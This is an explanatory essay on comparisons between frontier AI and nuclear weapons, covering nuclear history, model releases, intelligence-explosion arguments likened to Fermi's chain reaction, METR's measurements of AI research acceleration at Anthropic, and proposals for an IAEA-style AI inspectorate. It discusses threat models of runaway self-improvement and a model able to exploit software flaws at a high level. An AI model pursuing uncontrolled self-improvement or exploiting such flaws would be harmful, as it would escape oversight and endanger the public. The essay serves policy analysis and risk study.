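# Comparing frontier AI releases to nuclear weapons: how the comparison is used and whether it holds

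## What people compare when they liken AI to nuclear weapons

Company heads, officials and journalists often describe artificial intelligence (AI) in words taken from the history of nuclear weapons, but they mean different things by them. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", a remark that Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, cites as typical of government rhetoric. In April 2026 Krishnan (2026), in *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, called Claude Mythos Preview the "nuclear moment" of its maker, the AI company Anthropic. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, but Krishnan immediately added that he did not mean "destructive equivalence". On 30 June 2026 John Ratcliffe, the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told a technology conference in Washington that one could fairly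 describe what the most advanced AI models can do as "akin to digital nuclear weapons", according to The Record's *CIA chief highlights major shifts in agency's tech approach*.

Ratcliffe was talking about a capability that rivals might also get, Krishnan about makers who may lose control of what they made, and Wright about a national effort. Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy has become more popular than the alternatives, which include electricity, the Industrial Revolution, contact with extraterrestrials and at least fifty others. Its popularity makes it worth examining each comparison separately, since a person can consistently accept one and reject another.

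### The nuclear history behind the comparison

In 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered in Berlin that uranium breaks into lighter elements when struck by neutrons. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus splits and releases energy, a process they named fission. Fission also releases neutrons that can split more nuclei (neutron multiplication), so a large enough lump of the right material can explode. By March 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, working in Britain, had calculated that the lump might weigh on the order of ten kilograms, light enough for a bomber to carry.

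Fear of a German bomb drove the American effort. The Manhattan Project, which the United States ran from 1942 with British and Canadian help, employed nearly 130,000 people at its peak and cost nearly $2 billion, or about $28 billion in 2025 money. More than 80 percent of the money went on plants to produce enriched uranium and plutonium. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bombs, accounted for a small part of the cost. Nuclear policy still relies on the fact that the hardest thing to get is a physical material, and that making it takes factories that are difficult to hide.

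The project exploded its first device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in the Trinity test. That month Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American work, and about seventy other scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan first refused to surrender. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. Estimates of deaths in the two cities by the end of 1945 range from about 110,000 to 210,000.

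The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. Both countries then built vastly more powerful thermonuclear weapons, in which a fission explosion sets off the fusion of hydrogen. At first, their designers did not fully understand them. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026), the text of a talk on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans in nearly all cognitive work), opens with Castle Bravo, a 1954 American test in the Pacific. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because they had assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing to the explosion. The fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. By the mid-1980s the world had roughly 70,000 warheads, nearly all of them American or Soviet.

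Governments tried to limit the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, a policy known as non-proliferation. The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Its other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five nuclear-weapon states agree to pursue disarmament.

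The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957 and based in Vienna, checks states' declarations of their nuclear material and facilities. Its inspectors count and weigh material, take samples, and install seals and cameras. The agency also promotes civilian uses of nuclear technology. It cannot force a state to stop anything, but its governing board can report a violation to the UN Security Council. The record is mixed. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*), and arms control agreements that took decades to build have collapsed.

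### Frontier models and what a release changes

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time, so a model loses the label as better ones appear. A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well on a huge body of examples. Training a frontier model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, but anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them onto a hard drive.

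Releasing a model means making it available to people outside the company that developed it. Release is separate from creation because the developer's staff can use the model, and any dangerous ability it has, for as long as they like before releasing it. How much a release matters depends on who gets access and whether they get the weights.

In a restricted release, the developer gives chosen organisations access to a model and usually keeps the weights on computers it controls. Partners send requests to the model, and the developer can monitor their use and cut off their access. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview this way to Project Glasswing, a group of more than fifty companies, for defensive security work. Krishnan points out the difficulty with widening such a group, which is that a model that can find flaws to repair them can also find flaws to exploit them.

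With a public release, anyone in the countries the company serves can sign up. The developer still holds the weights and can refuse requests, ban users or withdraw the model, but its safeguards must withstand millions of strangers, some of them patient and skilled, who may try to get around them. A model can move from limited to public release quickly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) announced a limited preview on 26 June and said general availability would follow in the coming weeks. The public release came thirteen days later, on 9 July, after the US administration had asked for a delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

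Publishing the weights is a much bigger step, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, and anyone with some skill can retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer cannot monitor or recall those copies. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is a large open-weight model. The Chinese news report *AI“大脑”上新！国产人工智能开启实用“能办事”时代* (Qianlong, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters (roughly, the number of weights) and calls it the largest open-source model in the world.

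There is no obvious nuclear counterpart to any of this. A weapons test shows that a device works but doesn't let anyone else use it. Gibbons quotes two experts who see no nuclear equivalent to publicly releasing a general-use capability that people can improve. Perhaps the nearest thing to open weights would be a state giving away finished bombs along with a cheap way to copy them, which no state has done. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) contrasts fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, with AI models, which spread cheaply once someone releases the weights.

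### Seven uses of the comparison

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons may be talking about the size of an advance, its suddenness, its destructive power, the strategic advantage it gives, the responsibility of its builders, or how to govern it. Sometimes they mean only that the news is big. These uses often appear together, and Krishnan's short article contains at least four.

On size, Krishnan argues that the atomic bomb was more than a bigger bomb because it changed what one state could force another to do, and he sees a similar "step change" in Mythos. His evidence is that the model turned known software flaws into working attacks 72.4 percent of the time, whereas Anthropic's earlier models had a low success rate. Test results can confirm or refute a claim about how much a new model differs from earlier ones, but such a claim doesn't imply anything about how many people the model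 could kill.

A large advance need not be sudden. Computing power grew by many orders of magnitude over half a century without transforming the world overnight. Krishnan claims that Mythos was a sudden advance. He had finished a six-month analysis of AI-enabled cyberattacks on the day of the announcement, and his threat model, "seemingly alarmist at breakfast, was too conservative by dinner". One expert's surprise is weaker evidence than a measured break in the trend, because experts can also be surprised by gradual developments.

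Most readers probably think first of destructive power. The standard example is the 2023 statement on extinction risk, in which AI researchers and company heads ranked the danger from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Krishnan rejects this comparison for Mythos because no zero-day exploit (an attack through a flaw unknown to those who could fix it) has killed on the scale of a nuclear weapon. A president who orders a launch can kill multitudes within half an hour, but when the head of an AI company releases a model, Gibbons argues, any mass harm comes later, through people who use it maliciously. *Today’s AI Threat*, from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), prefers a comparison with nuclear winter, the global disruption that could follow a nuclear war as smoke blocks the sun. It finds the resemblance in disinformation, polarisation and synthetic media, which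 are already doing damage. On that view, the main danger is a slow cascade of failures, and the day of a model's release may matter rather little.

American officials tend to have strategic advantage in mind. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Ratcliffe spoke of "digital nuclear weapons" while warning that the country's rivals were also pursuing AI and that the United States had to move quickly. According to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, *美国中情局局长：白宫将人工智能视为数字核武器* (2026), he said that the capabilities would be comparable to such weapons if someone misused them. That condition is often left out, which makes his warning about misuse sound like a description of an arsenal. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, was more explicit in 2024 when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI. Such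 comparisons draw on the years after 1945, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes experts and officials looking to the brief American monopoly and to Cold War deterrence for lessons about superintelligence.

Here the comparison can support opposite policies, depending on how long a lead is expected to last. The bomb gave coercive power to the few states that could afford the factories. Krishnan worries that Mythos could give such power to nearly anyone, and he reports Anthropic's estimate that others will match the model within six to eighteen months. Somebody who expects a lasting monopoly has a reason to try to build the capability first. If the lead lasts only a year and criminals then get the capability, the case for spending that year repairing software is stronger.

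People who compare the builders of AI with the builders of the bomb usually cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The AI Industry as You Know It Died Today* quotes a March 2026 article in The Atlantic, according to which he seems to regard today's AI researchers as comparable to the Manhattan Project's scientists. Krishnan writes that Amodei has for years kept copies of Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* on the company's coffee tables. Krishnan's own lesson from this is that the scientists failed to control how others used their weapon. The two positions are not quite parallel, because Szilard and his colleagues could only petition a president, while the head of an AI company can decide whether to release a model, at least until a government intervenes. For that reason Gibbons compares company heads with the American president, who alone can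 order a nuclear launch. She considers the analogy useful insofar as it draws attention to how much responsibility one person holds.

Some comparisons concern the institutions that could govern AI. In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and two colleagues proposed an international body like the IAEA for the most capable AI systems, and other writers have looked for lessons in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Believing that the danger is great does not automatically mean supporting such a body. Makrehchi argues that AI resembles nuclear technology in its consequences, since failures could be irreversible and catastrophic, but he warns that treaty-like approaches may be too slow for something that spreads as software. IAEA inspectors count nuclear material. An equivalent agency for AI would need something comparably scarce to count, and advanced chips are a more promising candidate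 than model weights, which anyone with a copy can duplicate.

Some writers also use "nuclear" simply to mean huge. A commentator who writes that a company "dropped a nuke" on its competitors means that the announcement was impressive and bad for their business, with no implication for weapons policy. In headlines, this use is hard to distinguish from the serious ones. Someone who sees only the title of Krishnan's article can't know that Krishnan disclaims any equivalence in destruction a few paragraphs later.

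### Three questions for every case

The same three questions apply whenever somebody reaches for a nuclear comparison.

1. What exactly is the speaker comparing? The subject may be one model, AI in general, a company or a race between states, and the point of resemblance may be any of the seven above.

2. What evidence supported the comparison at the time? Trinity gave its observers an explosion whose energy they could measure. The evidence about a new model is usually a set of test results, often from the company that made it and hopes to sell it, and sometimes it is only one person's impression. The date matters because a later model may do what an earlier one could not, which does not make an unsupported claim about the earlier one any better founded.

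3. What did people do afterwards? Conduct is a check on language. Ratcliffe, in the same speech as his weapons remark, said that the CIA could not afford to wait for "a risk-free approach" to new technology, and he praised a cut in the time it takes to adopt such technology from nearly three years to about six months. His audience would have had trouble inferring that policy from the comparison alone. Conduct needs interpreting too: a company may hold a model back because it is dangerous or because it lacks the computers to serve everyone, and a quick public release may follow real improvements. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" to GPT-5.6 before its public release, as Axios reported.

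## The chain reaction as a model of sudden AI progress

The nuclear comparison with the most mathematics in it is older than any frontier model. It likens AI that improves AI to neutrons that release more neutrons, and people use it to explain how progress that was gradual for decades could suddenly run away. The classic statement of the runaway comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking in the Second World War. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

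1. An "ultraintelligent" machine is one that far surpasses every human, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called such a machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

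Toby Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the repetition in the last step is only implicit in Good's text. This repetition is also the weakest part of the argument. Suppose every machine designs a better successor, but each improvement is half the size of the one before. The improvements continue forever, but their total never reaches twice the first. Good's premises allow this outcome as easily as an explosion. Distinguishing between the two requires an estimate of how much further improvement each improvement brings, and the argument contains none.

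### Fermi's pile

Physicists faced the same question about uranium and could answer it by calculation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, drew the parallel in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008). His example is the first nuclear reactor, a layered pile of graphite and uranium that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago. Whether such a pile sustains a reaction depends on its multiplication factor, k. This is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, and it is lower when more neutrons escape or are absorbed without splitting a nucleus. Each generation of fissions is smaller than the last if k is below 1 and larger if k is above 1.

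With k = 0.99, the total number of fissions never exceeds 100 times the starting number, because the sum 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... approaches 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. With k = 1.01, the fissions per generation grow about 21,000-fold after 1,000 steps, and they keep growing as long as k stays at 1.01. A bomb needs a much higher k. If every fission caused two more, 80 generations would produce more than 10²⁴ fissions, about as many as there are atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. A generation in a bomb lasts around a hundred-millionth of a second, so 80 generations take less than a millionth of a second.

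Fermi had calculated that k would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. On 2 December 1942, with layer 57 in place, his team drew out the last control rod, a strip of wood covered in neutron-absorbing cadmium, a little at a time. After each pull the neutron count rose and then levelled off, because k was still just under 1. In that state, stray neutrons keep starting new chains but every chain dies out, so the count settles at a level proportional to 1/(1 − k). In mid-afternoon Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and correctly predicted that this time the count would keep climbing. With k at 1.0006, the intensity doubled every two minutes.

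At k = 0.9994, each stray neutron would have caused about 1,700 fissions before the reaction died out. Yudkowsky argues that someone without Fermi's theory would have expected layer 57 to behave much like layer 56.

The first chain reaction grew slowly. At k = 1.0006, doubling took about 1,150 generations, each lasting about a tenth of a second on average, or roughly two minutes in all. Generations were that long mainly because a small fraction of neutrons emerge seconds after the fission that produced them. Fermi's team therefore had plenty of time to push the rods back in. A process can cross a threshold and still grow slowly just beyond it, and an intelligence explosion might begin that way too.

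Yudkowsky called the analogy inexact because discoveries differ from one another more than fissions do, and nobody can make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. He therefore expected AI progress to be less smooth than the pile's exponential curve, but thought one might still consider the process as a whole and ask what an AI's average multiplication factor was. A reader commenting on the essay objected, fairly in 2008, that Fermi had a mechanism precise enough to predict the result in advance, while Yudkowsky had no model that would put numbers on his prediction.

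### From k to r

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later recast the problem as a question about the returns on using intelligence to make more intelligence, which he called open. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), written for the research organisation Forethought, tried to answer it with data. The paper concerns software efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. For a field that has done 1,000 researcher-years of work, r is 2 if another 1,000 would make its software four times as efficient, and 0.5 if they would improve efficiency by only 41 percent, which is half a doubling.

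The value r = 1 matters once AI does all the research. Doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research accumulates twice as fast. But each doubling of efficiency also takes more research than the last, because the accumulated total must grow by the same proportion from a larger base. At r = 1 these effects cancel, and every doubling takes the same time. Each doubling takes about 11 percent less time than the one before at r = 1.2, and about 19 percent more at r = 0.8.

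For any r above 1, the shrinking intervals between doublings add up to a finite time. If the first doubling took three months and r stayed at 1.2, the formula would reach infinite efficiency in a little over two years. Infinite efficiency is impossible, so some limit on software efficiency must slow progress before then, and the size of the explosion depends on how far away that limit is.

Although k and r share a critical value of 1, they behave differently on either side of it. The reaction in a pile dies out when k is below 1, whereas AI research with r below 1 keeps improving software, but more and more slowly. When k is constant and above 1, the reaction doubles at regular intervals, which is how software improves when r is exactly 1. Growth with r above 1 would therefore eventually be faster than in Fermi's pile.

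To estimate r, researchers compare past growth in research effort with past gains in efficiency. Eth and Davidson concluded from such evidence that the feedback loop could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a logarithmic midpoint of 1.2, which allows for anything from a pronounced slowdown to a very fast explosion. These estimates are much less precise than Fermi's, which located the threshold for a chain reaction to within one layer of a 57-layer pile.

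The main difficulty for the chain-reaction model is the limited supply of chips. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and if ten times as many AI researchers have to share the same machines, most of them may spend their time waiting. Training a new model from scratch also takes months, however quickly somebody thinks of a better design. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient too, so both could get progressively faster on the same chips. Their reply is stronger if researchers can learn most of what they need from small experiments than if important results appear only in very large training runs.

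### METR's measurements at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was direct evidence on whether AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October investigating the question, and published its results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

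The main public measurement tracks how fast Anthropic's models improve on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. METR estimated that these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

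Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that people who looked only at released models might instead see a single step up at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace in the same period. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds better AI.) He thinks the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule that reading out.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the doubled pace. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration and that other factors were more important in late 2025. METR also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

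Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version. Capability grows with both chips and software. If each contributed half of the earlier progress and chips kept growing at the old rate, software progress would have to triple for the total to double. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. In a simple model that weights them equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain takes four to nine times the labour. Cotra raises the estimate to perhaps tenfold because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold. The two figures are surprisingly close, although self-reports of this kind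 are weak evidence and each step of the calculation rests on an assumption.

None of this establishes that r is above 1. AI tools might double the speed of research once and then meet diminishing returns, or the gains might compound. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026) is more cautious in *Updates from METR report*. He now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he used to think, but is only moderately more inclined to expect an explosion afterwards. He thinks the result rules out the strong version of the bottleneck argument, that extra labour hardly helps without extra chips, because labour has already about doubled the pace. Chips could still become the constraint later, which he always found more plausible, and some algorithms may emerge only at larger scales of training. He expects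 full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if no explosion follows.

The evidence that would help most is not public. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Calculating r for Anthropic would require much the same information. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot check the reasoning behind that finding.

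Publishing the redacted evidence might not end the dispute, since METR writes that much of it had several plausible interpretations. But the public now has to rely on METR's account, whereas everyone in Fermi's squash court could watch the recorder's pen. METR's account deserves some weight because METR took no payment from Anthropic, disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer there, and criticised the redactions even though it might lose future access by doing so.

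Anthropic's safety policy contains something like a critical value. It sets a threshold that is met when progress, observed or expected, is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, while Cotra read METR's findings as evidence that it already had. In an amended filing of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR looked back at the models of July. It agreed with Anthropic that their catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

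### How big was the nuclear jump?

People often confuse the suddenness of a nuclear chain reaction with the jump in the power of weapons between 1940 and 1945. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) separates the two. Yudkowsky's analogy is about the first, in which a pile goes from nearly inert to very reactive as it passes critical mass. Grace attributes the jump in weapons to the enormous gap between the energy in chemical bonds and the energy in nuclei, with no source of intermediate strength between them. Chemical explosives also work by chain reactions, so chain reactions alone don't explain the jump. Grace sees no obvious counterpart to the energy gap in AI, so a person who accepts the pile analogy has no particular reason to expect AI to arrive as abruptly as the bomb did.

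The first fission bombs were a huge jump in explosive power. The heaviest conventional bomb of the Second World War, the British Grand Slam, weighed about ten tonnes and exploded with the force of roughly 6.5 tonnes of TNT. The first fission bombs yielded around 20,000 tonnes, some 3,000 times as much, and the Nagasaki bomb weighed less than half as much as a Grand Slam. Grace estimates that the best explosive of 1945 was 4,500 times as powerful as TNT per kilogram. The best explosive of 1940 was less than twice as powerful as TNT.

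AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits a trend to earlier progress in explosives and estimates how many years that trend would have taken to reach the power of the atomic bomb. Gunpowder, from around the year 800, has about half the power of TNT by weight, and the best chemical explosive before the bomb, from 1942, has about 1.8 times. Explosives had thus improved by a factor of roughly 3.6 in eleven centuries, doubling about every 600 years. The bomb added another eleven doublings at once, or about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. A linear trend, or one that leaves out gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

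The jump disappears when explosives are compared by cost per unit of energy. AI Impacts estimates that an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per tonne of TNT equivalent to manufacture, in 2014 dollars, compared with about $10,500 for TNT and $5,600 for ammonium nitrate. Spreading the cost of the Manhattan Project over the first nine bombs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The evidence is thin, and it compares whole nuclear weapons with bare explosive, which understates the cost of conventional weapons. Militaries also care about the cost of destruction, which includes delivery. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* estimates that nuclear bombing was competitive in cost with firebombing during the war, even with development costs included, and ten times cheaper by 1950. The change on that measure was large but took about five years.

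AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. Progress may be smoother on the measures people care about most, because they search hard for improvements there and tend to find many small ones. AI developers care a great deal about benchmark scores and cost per task.

By the same method, METR's result puts Anthropic about one year ahead of its earlier trend, after twelve months at double the old rate. The difference between this and the bomb's 7,000 years is mostly due to how slowly explosives had been improving. If their power had doubled every year before 1945, the bomb would have been only eleven years ahead of trend. In a field that moves as fast as AI, even a very large jump in capability will look small when measured in years. METR also measured a change in the rate of progress, which can add up to a large lead without any single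 release standing out.

### Why a benchmark score is not a yield

One could instead ask for a nuclear-sized multiple, say 4,500 times the previous best, but benchmark scores don't provide a suitable unit. Energy has a unit that doesn't depend on who is measuring, and twenty kilotons is twice ten kilotons whatever the target. A benchmark score is a percentage of tasks that somebody chose. It cannot exceed 100, and a rise from 90 to 95 halves the errors, while a rise from 40 to 45 cuts them by only a twelfth. Models soon master a test, and its successor has a different scale. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* explains, this leaves no common scale on which to plot a long-term trend.

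METR's best-known attempt at a natural unit is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half its attempts. Understanding AI reports that METR estimated twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That was twice the figure for the previous leader two months earlier. A jump of nuclear size, a factor of 4,500, would raise twelve hours to about 27 years of a programmer's work, so it would at least be recognisable. But the confidence interval for the twelve-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours, so it is hard to be sure even of the doubling.

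A tenfold increase in time horizon can also represent different amounts of progress, depending on where it starts. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

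Indexes that combine many tests avoid some of these problems, but "twice as fast" is meaningful on an index only if equal steps represent equal gains. One safeguard is to check whether different measures agree. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, from April 2026, finds acceleration in three of four measures and links it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch also had to account for companies releasing models more often, which can make progress seem faster than it is. METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published two weeks after the Anthropic assessment, warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

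In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark indexes with those that OpenAI and Google report for real research tasks inside their own companies, at an 80 percent success rate. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. By comparison, physicists' estimates of the Trinity test's yield range only from about 21 to 25 kilotons.

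## The 2023 extinction statement and the Oppenheimer comparison

The nuclear comparison with the most eminent backers is not based on any measurement. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared in one sentence that the whole world should make it a priority to reduce the danger of human extinction from AI, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 300 people had signed by then, Fortune (2023) reported. They included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models. Meta's leaders did not sign, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

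Several signatories had worked on nuclear risks. Angela Kane had been the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, Christine Parthemore ran a centre on strategic weapons, and the climate scientist Alan Robock had spent decades studying nuclear winter.

In a short preamble, the Center explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the worst risks of AI. It wanted to open up discussion and show experts how many of their colleagues shared the worry. That helps explain why the statement was so short, since a longer one would have given more people a reason not to sign. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, gave a plainer reason for the statement in ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

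The statement compares priorities. It lists AI among the dangers that governments should work to reduce, but does not describe how AI might kill people, how quickly, or how probably. Pandemics are on the same list, although viruses and warheads have almost nothing in common except that both deserve a great deal of prevention. The word "extinction" applies only to AI, so a signatory could consistently believe that nuclear war is much more likely than an AI catastrophe but would leave more survivors.

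This distinction disappeared almost at once. The Center headlined its own press release "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", and Fortune described threats to human survival "on par with nuclear warfare". CISAC's essay on nuclear winter objects to equating AI with the sudden effects of a nuclear attack. That is a fair criticism of those headlines but a less fair one of the statement itself, which Robock could sign without changing his views on slow catastrophes.

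The only evidence the statement offers is the judgement of the people who signed it. The press release attributes the danger to "advanced, future AI systems", so no test of a 2023 model could have settled the matter. Informed judgement has some value as evidence, particularly when it comes from people with no product to sell, but it is much weaker evidence than a measured explosion.

Hendrycks also said that "we need to be having the conversations that nuclear scientists were having" before the bomb existed. The most consequential of those conversations were about secrecy. From 1939 Szilard urged physicists to withhold their results on neutron multiplication so that Germany would not learn from them, and by 1940 American journals were cooperating. The Center instead tried to get as many people as possible talking.

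### An inspectorate for superintelligence

Eight days before the statement, Altman and his colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought it conceivable that AI would exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years, and that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for the most powerful systems. Any project above a threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test them against safety standards, and limit their deployment. Companies might adopt some of the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could then enforce them. The authority would focus on existential risk and let national governments decide questions such as what an AI may say.

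The real IAEA also has inspections, standards and thresholds. Its inspectors use a threshold called a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might make one bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency publishes safety standards too, but these mostly don't bind its members. The authority OpenAI proposed would have been considerably stronger, because it could have imposed restrictions as well as reported violations.

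A closer precedent is the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, a plan that Oppenheimer largely wrote for the US government in 1946. It proposed an international authority that would own the world's fissile material and run the dangerous plants. The United States took a modified version to the United Nations, the Soviet Union rejected it, and the weaker IAEA followed eleven years later.

In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) consider whether inspectors could monitor AI as they monitor plutonium. They start from a real similarity, which is that few actors can get enough enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb, or enough advanced chips for a frontier model. They say the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Large data centres also use a lot of electricity, which is why OpenAI suggested tracking energy as well as computing.

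The comparison is weaker when it comes to inspection. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can distinguish civilian from military use fairly clearly. Klyman and Piliero find no such line in AI, where a system that helps chemists design medicines could also help somebody make a nerve agent. A chip looks the same in either case. The number of developers also makes inspection harder. By Klyman and Piliero's count, firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two.

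AI thresholds are also harder to keep current than nuclear ones. As software becomes more efficient, developers need fewer chips to reach a given capability, so a limit that catches every dangerous project one year may miss some the next. Better bomb designs also need less plutonium, but physics limits how far the amount can fall. Because finished weights are easy to copy, an AI inspectorate would have its best chance to act during a large training run, before the weights are finished.

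Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should put more effort into restraining behaviour than into containing the technology. One of their examples is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, but by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Governments agree to norms more readily than to inspections partly because they can break norms with less risk of being noticed.

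### Oppenheimer as a model for AI's builders

Oppenheimer's life is contradictory enough to support several comparisons. Hinton used him to explain curiosity. According to The Week's *Geoffrey Hinton*, when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, he would paraphrase Oppenheimer's remark that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. Hinton had stopped saying this by May 2023, when he left Google and told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work. He consoled himself instead with "the normal excuse" that somebody else would have done it. By August 2026 he was gloomier still. *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?* (Garton Ash, 2026) quotes him as saying "My intuition is, we're toast".

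Oppenheimer made the original remark at the 1954 hearing on whether he should keep his security clearance, while explaining why his resistance to the hydrogen bomb had faded once there was a workable design. He added that people argue about what to do with such a thing only after the technical success. Hinton's paraphrase omits this second point, which best fits a company that trains a model first and decides about its release later.

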